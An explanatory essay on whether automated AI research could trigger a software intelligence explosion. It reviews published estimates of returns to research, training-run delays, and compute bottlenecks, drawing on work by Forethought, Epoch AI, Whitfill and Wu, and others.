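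The speed-up doesn't need to be exponential. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that growth with the square of the number of generations would be enough. The second generation would be 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. Growth only in proportion to the number of generations (2 times, 3 times, 4 times) would not be enough.

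Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Allowing for rising difficulty, as in the earlier chip example, makes little difference, since the total only goes from four years to less than five. The example also assumes that new chips arrive as soon as researchers have designed them, which is much less realistic. Factories take time to build and need a great deal of capital, and faster thinking doesn't make machine tools arrive sooner.

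### Three-month training runs

A software intelligence explosion doesn't require new factories, though it may require new training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the length of a leading training run at about three months, with one to two years between major models. If three months were a fixed minimum, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity, but that leaves open how much the minimum would slow progress.

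One can test this on the earlier example with λ = 1, β = 0.72 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Suppose the AI researchers work continuously, but their improvements reach the research workforce only once every three months.

| Month | Software improvement if gains take effect at once | Software improvement with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 | 79-fold | 18-fold |
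| 24 | 24,000-fold | 84-fold |
| 36 | Infinite since month 26 | 23,000-fold |

The delay removes the singularity and postpones the fastest growth by about a year. But the third year would still bring about as much progress as three years at the initial pace, and the fourth about as much as nine, if software did not reach its limits first. Because *r* is above 1 in this example, each round achieves more doublings than the one before. A real delay might be longer than three months, because a training run cannot easily include discoveries made after it starts.

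Starting a new training run every month would not solve the problem. A new model would appear every month, but each would still be based on research at least three months old, and the overlapping runs would have to share the same chips.

Companies could, however, make training runs shorter. If a better algorithm halves the compute that a model needs, a company can train either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double about six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of its runs. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest explosions most, because in an extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the company needs two.

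This estimate assumes that training runs shrink gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as today but the latest training run was still long. From then on, the company divides its compute between research and continuous retraining. The model gives the following times until software quality becomes infinite:

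| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a 100-day training run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless runs become shorter beforehand or companies find large gains that need no retraining. The model's curve still reaches infinity because the model sets no minimum retraining time. With Ord's minimum, the curve would stop getting steeper in this way at some point, although it could already be very steep by then.

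More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because of the sequential steps that Trammell describes. Beyond that, the company has to change its training method.

### Improving a model after its main training

Many improvements don't require a new model. Developers can fine-tune an existing one, give it better tools or instructions, or rewrite the software that manages its work. They can also reduce the computing resources it needs, for example by storing its weights with less precision, which allows more or faster copies on the same chips. The gain can come within days.

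Ord doubts that such changes are enough to keep the loop going, though if they were, the length of pre-training would hardly matter. The loops in AI development range from decades for a new method of making chips, to months for better pre-training, to seconds for changes in the software around a model. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that kept rewriting the software around its model would probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model itself would stay the same.

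A company could still gain a lot from combining the loops. Quick improvements would raise the number and speed of its AI researchers during each training run, so more discoveries would be ready for the next one. In the calculation with three-month rounds, all gains came only at the end of a round, so it is too pessimistic to the extent that these quick improvements work.

Ord expects growth to pass through several phases if each round of improvement multiplies capability by a constant factor and takes at least some minimum time. While AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, at machine speed, and later levels off as capability approaches some limit. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

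Early measurements may not show which of these paths a company is on. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many readers of the standard models would expect a singularity. This pattern would multiply capability about 310-fold in a year, but capability would remain finite however long the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the post-training that rewards models for answers a computer can check.

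## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

Published estimates of *r* for AI research range from about 0.8 to 4. A fully automated loop accelerates only if *r* is above 1, so the estimates don't settle whether it would accelerate. They differ mainly because researchers disagree about how to measure progress in AI software and whose work counts as research input.

### Progress divided by effort

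No company has fully automated its research, but the record of human research provides a way to estimate *r*. As with computer chips, one divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. The output is usually algorithmic efficiency. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts its growth at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which means that efficiency doubles every nine months. The number of staff at leading AI companies grows at 0.86 a year and doubles every 9.7 months:

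*r* = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. If efficiency took three weeks longer to double, *r* would be 1.

An *r* of 1.07 would also produce very little acceleration. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress would take about seven and a half years to rise tenfold, compared with 23 months at an *r* of 1.39. Over those seven and a half years, software would have to improve more than 10¹⁵-fold, which may not be possible. Whether *r* is 1.1 or 1.4 therefore matters about as much for an intelligence explosion as whether it is 0.9 or 1.1.

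### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for chess programs, whose ratings record progress in unusual detail. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought combined evidence from several fields in March 2025, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a new estimate for a Forethought simulation that August. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research input in three fields by the number of published papers. They made a separate calculation from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute.

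| Source | Data | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, plus judgement | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition, papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning, papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
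| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None |
| Tadepalli | Training and running costs, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals, the chess and Tadepalli ranges are 95% intervals, and Forethought's are judgements. The estimates also share data. For example, Davidson and Houlden start from an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, and Tadepalli takes one of two staff growth rates from Ho and Whitfill. The cluster of results a little above 1 is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

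Eth and Davidson also collected estimates from other areas. Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* were 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an *r* of 4. They advise being especially cautious about that figure. Their range of 1 to 4 is for research with a growing supply of chips, and they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply.

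### Training a model and running it

Most of these estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much compute it takes to run the model. These two amounts do not fall at the same rate. Developers with more training compute usually split it about equally between a larger model and more data. If a better algorithm cuts the necessary training compute to a quarter, the new model might therefore be half the size and train on half as much data. It would then take about half as much compute to run, so a fourfold gain in training efficiency would yield only a twofold gain in running efficiency.

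Davidson and Houlden conclude that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times as efficient to run. If the gain in running efficiency is only twofold, an *r* of 1.4 for training would correspond to an *r* of 0.7 for running.

A company could instead use the better algorithm to train a more capable model with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency in this way is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. That would make the usual estimates of *r* too low by half. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Ho and Whitfill point out that very little data exists on how intelligence translates into research output.

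### Gains that grow with compute

Some software improvements are worth more to a company with more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the ones they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

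They then repeated the comparison at different scales. The biggest change of the period was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a modest level of performance, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, but at a more demanding level it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating this trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

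| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The gains in the first two rows grow with compute. For very small models, the same innovations brought only about a 20-fold improvement.

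This also makes the speed of progress depend on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer of the same size. Adding chips is enough to keep the first measure growing, without any new discoveries.

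Estimates of *r* that credit such gains to researchers are too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If only the 2.6-fold gain counted, efficiency would have risen by 9% a year, and dividing that by the growth rate of company staff would give an *r* of about 0.1.

That figure is probably much too low, however. A fixed stock of chips can still be very large. If a company with today's chips invented a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, it would get the full benefit of that design at its current scale. It would lose only the further gain each year from using the design with more chips. The experiments also used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. And they did not test better training data or better ways of dividing text into tokens, which may account for some of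 the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

### How fast are running costs falling?

Prices measure the cost of running AI systems more directly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. If better software were the only cause, dividing this rate of decline by the growth rate of company staff would give an *r* of 3. But prices also fall when chips become cheaper and when competition lowers profit margins.

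In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of shrinking margins, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year. Software accounted for the remaining fall of about threefold a year.

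On a test of graduate-level science questions, the software component was 3.22-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.36. The 90% interval is 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold, or an *r* between 0.5 and 2.2. Nobody has yet separated Epoch AI's newer figure into components in the same way. Removing a 1.3-fold hardware gain from it would leave a tenfold gain from software and margins together, so the *r* for software could be as high as 2.7 if margins stayed the same.

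Even the software component may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. A developer can make a small model cheaper to run by training it for longer or on the outputs of a larger model. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running costs takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the fall in prices therefore came from the growth of training compute, which biases *r* upwards.

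Average rates also combine very different rates at different levels of performance. In the same price data, the cost of achieving the highest scores on a science test fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. But running the best model became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. At a constant price, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast. An automated workforce would need models near the top of this range, where software has apparently been improving fastest but each answer takes the most compute.

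Tadepalli combines four measures to get the growth rate of 0.92, giving half the weight to the price data and splitting the rest equally among training efficiency for language models, training efficiency for image recognition, and the 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale. Whether *r* is above or below 1 depends on the weights. It would be 0.92 if all four measures had equal weight, and 1.26 if the 2.6-fold gain were left out.

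### Whose work counts?

Research input is just as hard to measure. A count of papers on language, for example, leaves out some of the people responsible for progress in language models, because these models use residual connections, which owe much to work on image recognition. A count of company staff leaves out university researchers.

Leaving some researchers out of the count does not bias *r* if their number grows as fast as the number counted. But Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. Including universities would then lower the growth of research input and raise *r*. The correction would be small if academic ideas rarely work at the scale of the largest models. Also, if companies that hire quickly have to accept less skilled researchers, effective research input grows more slowly than the headcount, which would raise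 *r* too.

Changing the measure of research input can change the answer more than switching between most measures of efficiency. The following table divides the four growth rates that Tadepalli uses by three possible growth rates of research input. The number of staff at leading companies grows at a rate of 0.86 a year. Including compute for experiments raises the rate to 1.15. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23% a year, a continuous rate of 0.21.

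| Measure of efficiency | Leading companies' staff | Staff and compute | Staff across the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs, software only | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Training, language models | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Training, image recognition | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The last column is right only if the average engineer in the sector contributes as much as one at a leading company, which seems unlikely. But the first column is right only if engineers outside the leading companies contribute nothing, or if their numbers grow as fast as those inside. The true *r* for a given measure of efficiency could lie anywhere between the two.

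The periods do not match well either, since the price data begin in April 2024 and the staff figures in late 2022. For most fields there is only an average rate of progress, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady. If reasoning models sped up progress, a long-run average would understate the recent rate.

### Five adjustments to one estimate

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for several of these errors at once. They start from Epoch AI's *r* of 1.4 for image recognition, which they consider the best data available, and adjust it in five steps:

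| Adjustment | Direction | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better training also produces more capable models | Up | 2.8 |
| The data omit improvements after the main training run | Up | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | Down | 3 |
| Some past gains came from working at new, larger scales | Down | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits by the time of full automation | Down | 1.2 |

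The second adjustment covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better instructions and tools. Eth and Davidson report that a single technique often improves performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. But because such gains may run out, Davidson and Houlden raise *r* by only 45%.

For the fourth adjustment, Davidson and Houlden compare two measures of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use the slower rate as a guide to progress when compute isn't growing, and reduce *r* in proportion.

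The final value depends heavily on the first adjustment, which doubles *r* to allow for greater capability. With the other steps unchanged, using the 1.7 from machine-learning experiments instead of 2 would give an *r* of 1.0, and using the 2.5 from human productivity studies would give 1.5. Without the adjustment, *r* would be 0.6.

### How many years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden use this estimate in a simulation of what happens after full automation. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation then draws four numbers at random, many times over, from these ranges:

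| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel researchers (as an exponent) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in tenfold improvements | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The exponent in the third row is lower than λ because it also accounts for the fixed supply of compute for experiments. As software improves, *r* falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit.

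The distance to that limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up and learns. They assume that the first AI system able to automate research will take 10²⁸ operations to train, so matching human efficiency would require a 10,000-fold improvement. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range from 100-fold to a million-fold.

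They then consider how much more efficiently an AI system could learn than a human. A brain receives very little data for its size, for example, and correcting this might improve efficiency 10-fold to 100,000-fold. Better teaching material might add another 3-fold to 300-fold. Multiplying all such factors gives an upper estimate of 10¹⁴, which they lower to 10¹⁰ because they may have counted some gains twice.

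The simulation compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years into one year in 18%. A "year of progress" here includes past gains from software and compute, in equal parts. Since the simulated company has to make all its progress through software, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

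This makes it possible to check how much of the result comes from the feedback loop. If progress simply continued at its initial speed, without accelerating or slowing down, the assumed range of initial speed-ups would give the probabilities in the last column:

| Outcome | Simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
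| 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop barely changes the probabilities, presumably because runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows. The 57% therefore comes mostly from the assumed initial speed-up. The loop has a much larger effect on the chance of a very rapid burst of progress lasting a few months.

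The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. It includes a survey of five AI researchers, who expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, and the formula described earlier for combining researchers and compute. The roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at all also follows from the range Davidson and Houlden chose for *r*, which runs from a third of their central estimate to three times that estimate. With a central estimate of 1.0 instead of 1.2, the chance would have been 50%.

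The main criticism of the simulation is that its inputs are largely guesses. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this, writing that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They also note that less capable AI systems will probably have found many of the easier improvements before full automation, which the main simulation ignores. In a version where automation builds up over five years, the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But because that version begins earlier, it also starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

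### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data would add little, and that experiments would now be more informative. One proposed experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train old and new types of model on both old and new data, and see which change improves performance more. If better data accounts for most of the improvement, a workforce that only invents algorithms would achieve less than past trends suggest. AI systems might still improve the data, by filtering it or writing new problems to train on.

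They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements each team finds. Historically, teams with more compute may also have had better researchers, and random assignment would remove that difference. They further propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar, but only with very small models. Repeating their comparisons at the scale of the largest current models would take so much compute that only a few companies could do it.

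None of these experiments would measure *r* directly. To do that, someone would have to vary the total amount of research effort while keeping compute fixed, and measure how much efficiency improved. This is easier to do with AI agents than with human teams, although the result might not apply to more capable agents.

AI companies could also help by publishing how much compute their successive models need to reach the same level of performance, which would greatly improve estimates of the rate of efficiency progress. In Tadepalli's model, which also allows for tasks that AI cannot yet do, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

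## Can AI research accelerate without more compute?

The estimates of *r* come from years in which AI companies both hired more researchers and bought more chips. In a software intelligence explosion, only research labour would grow. AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, because theory rarely predicts how well a new design or training method will work. How much a larger workforce could achieve on the same chips therefore depends on how many experiments it can replace with better thinking.

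### What the elasticity of substitution measures

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily one input can replace another. At σ near 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. A standard formula for research effort is:

research effort = [w · K^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's amounts, and w is the weight of compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^w · L^(1−w). Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, labour rises 100-fold and compute stays the same:

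| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many researchers the company adds. A duplication penalty would further reduce the resulting gains in the pace of progress.

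Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress on fixed chips would become explosive:

- If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as in the model without compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of labour has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, further progress has to become easier as the field advances (β below 0). Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

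Progress can still accelerate for a while when σ is below 1, but labour matters less as it becomes more abundant. With a σ of 0.83, equal weights and an *r* of 3, for example, the acceleration ends once the workforce has grown 32-fold.

### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. They therefore fitted this equation:

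ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include employees who do no research. Wages come from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

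They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small models and need experiments close in size to the company's largest ones. Progress would then depend on how many of these experiments the company can afford, and each one becomes more expensive as the largest models grow. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

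A simple example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher, which gives a σ of 2. If the largest models also take 100 times as much compute to train, each near-frontier experiment becomes ten times more expensive relative to wages, yet the number of these experiments per researcher stays the same. Companies have not replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0.

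Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ if all compute counts equally | σ if experiments must grow with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But 0.89 is below 1, so calculating compute prices differently is enough to introduce a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be high, at about 300 times today's research effort.

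The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains why that equation fits the data so closely.

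The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which would leave nine times as much for everything else, though their estimate and the ratio may define training differently. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The study has 27 observations and gives two opposite answers, so it does not establish whether σ is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called its findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

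### If compute carries two thirds of the weight

Ho and Whitfill consider a σ of 1, which lies between these two results. They estimate the weight of compute from company budgets. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar spent on chips brings the same benefit as the last dollar spent on staff, and each input's share of the budget then equals its weight. They estimate that compute's share is between 59% and 75%, and use two thirds.

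Labour then has a weight of one third, so 100 times as many researchers would raise research effort only 4.6-fold. With K for experimental compute and C for the compute that runs the AI researchers, the growth equation becomes:

growth rate of A = δ · [K^(2/3) · (C · A)^(1/3)]^λ ÷ A^β

If K and C are fixed, the exponent on A is λ/3 − β. Progress accelerates only if this is positive, which requires an *r* above 3 instead of 1. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* by three, so that the threshold is 1 again, gives 0.42 for image recognition, 0.63 for language models and 0.32 for OpenAI. Only the top of the range for language models, at 1.07, exceeds 1.

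Other researchers make a smaller correction for fixed compute. Eth and Davidson of Forethought halve *r*, and Davidson and Houlden reduce it by a quarter. An uncorrected *r* of 1.5 would therefore be high enough under Davidson and Houlden's correction, but only half of what Ho and Whitfill require. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model but notes that it could be a bottleneck.

Budget shares are also an imperfect guide to these weights. Cunningham and colleagues note that if companies do not choose their inputs optimally, the shares reflect only what the companies believe about the value of each input. A workforce a hundred times larger would also probably organise research differently, so today's shares might not apply to it.

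### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

The threefold correction assumes that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Better software then multiplies both inputs:

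growth rate of A = δ · [(K · A)^(2/3) · (C · A)^(1/3)]^λ ÷ A^β

The two exponents on A inside the brackets add up to one, so the condition for acceleration is again that *r* is above 1. This holds even if σ is near 0, because labour and experiments grow in proportion.

The argument fails if experiments have to keep up with the company's best model. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a better algorithm makes experiments more efficient but also raises the level they have to reach, and the two effects cancel.

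The truth could be in between, with some of the efficiency gains allowing more useful experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weights and their *r* of 1.89 for language models, ten doublings of efficiency would have to provide about three doublings of useful experiments for progress to accelerate. With the *r* of 1.26 for image recognition, about seven doublings of useful experiments would be needed.

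Forethought also argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is evidence against a σ of zero in Whitfill and Wu's second version. It is weaker evidence about individual companies, since the leading ones may have kept running as many large experiments by acquiring a growing share of the world's chips.

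### What researchers have discovered with small experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that small experiments can be enough. It lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did. The researchers who invented the transformer trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight chips.

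Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used to train leading models grew faster, at four- to fivefold a year, so published experiments became smaller relative to the largest models.

These figures leave out a lot of the work behind each innovation. Barnett counts only the experiments in successful papers, not the failed ideas or the later tests that showed an innovation still worked in larger models. Companies also keep many of their discoveries secret, and those may have required more compute. But Barnett notes that researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, for example by stopping unpromising experiments early.

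Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable innovations help large models much more than small ones. This is the strongest evidence against relying on small experiments. A researcher with few chips could easily underestimate such an innovation, or reject one that makes small models worse but large models better.

Small experiments have already misled AI researchers once. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied how to split extra training compute between larger models and more data, and their results favoured larger models too strongly. A 2022 study found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the first study.

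But a series of small experiments can reveal more than a single one. Gundlach and colleagues themselves detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing only very small models. They already knew which design would succeed, though, whereas AI researchers would have to recognise such a trend among many unproven ideas.

Past innovations may also have suited large models because companies expected their compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. This could keep progress going, but the past record cannot show how fast, because the leading companies have never had to work with a fixed stock.

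### Advances that need almost no compute

Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations required a negligible amount of computation. Most are faster ways to carry out the same mathematical operations. Their results were identical, so researchers did not have to train a model to check that they were as good. Researchers still needed hardware for testing. One method for spreading training across many chips required the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s, though only for short tests.

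This kind of work suits large teams of AI agents, but the gains have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that a program already using half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Speeding up one part of a system also helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the running time. Such advances could therefore cause a burst of progress without sustaining an explosion.

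Forethought mentions other routes that may need few large experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models, or AI-generated training data. It argues that only one of them has to work. There is good evidence that such methods improve models, but little evidence that any of them could replace large experiments indefinitely.

### Better choice of experiments

AI researchers with better research taste would also need fewer experiments. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This suggests that researcher quality matters a great deal when compute is scarce, but the figure is only a guess about a hypothetical company. Nobody has measured how much less compute researchers with better taste need.

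Forethought bases its view of σ on the same kind of judgement. Economists' estimates for labour and physical capital in other industries imply a σ of roughly 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, unlimited labour could then speed up research by at most 2 to 100 times. Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because there are so many ways to save compute. It therefore expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1 in AI research.

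Forethought is right that factory data are a poor guide here. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, and the workers do not become smarter or faster. But Forethought's conclusion depends on giving compute and labour equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 times today's pace to about 8 times.

Forethought also thinks that compute would hardly hold back the early stages of an explosion. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort 32-fold at a σ of 1, and 10-fold at 0.83. Both are large increases, but the gap is already threefold, and it widens as the workforce grows. Forethought's overall estimate is a 10% to 40% chance that software progress alone multiplies effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. (Effective compute counts better algorithms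 as if they were extra chips.)

### When the supply of compute grows too

In practice, companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. More chips speed up research, but steady growth in compute does not make progress accelerate. For example, if compute is the limiting input and doubles every year, an *r* of 1 means that software efficiency also doubles every year.

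Compute can contribute to an acceleration only if better AI makes the supply of compute grow faster. For example, more capable AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the different feedback loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.63, the corrected value for language models, could therefore still produce an acceleration if loops through compute and data added another 0.4.

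The revenue loop already operates, but spending cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of this growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year.

AI could also improve the chips themselves or the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes explosions by which parts of this process AI has taken over:

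| Type of explosion | What AI does | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and code | Months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Also designs better chips and manufacturing methods | Many months, to adapt factories and produce the new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Also builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years, to build new factories | About 90% |

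The percentages are rough guesses for a scenario in which AI has fully automated the work in question and neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

The chance rises from the first type to the second because hardware research has had high returns. Forethought estimates about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research input, close to the estimate of *r* from transistor counts. It expects a lower figure when only the thinking part of the research grows, since chip designers and engineers also need physical experiments. Chip research could therefore also run short of equipment as labour grows.

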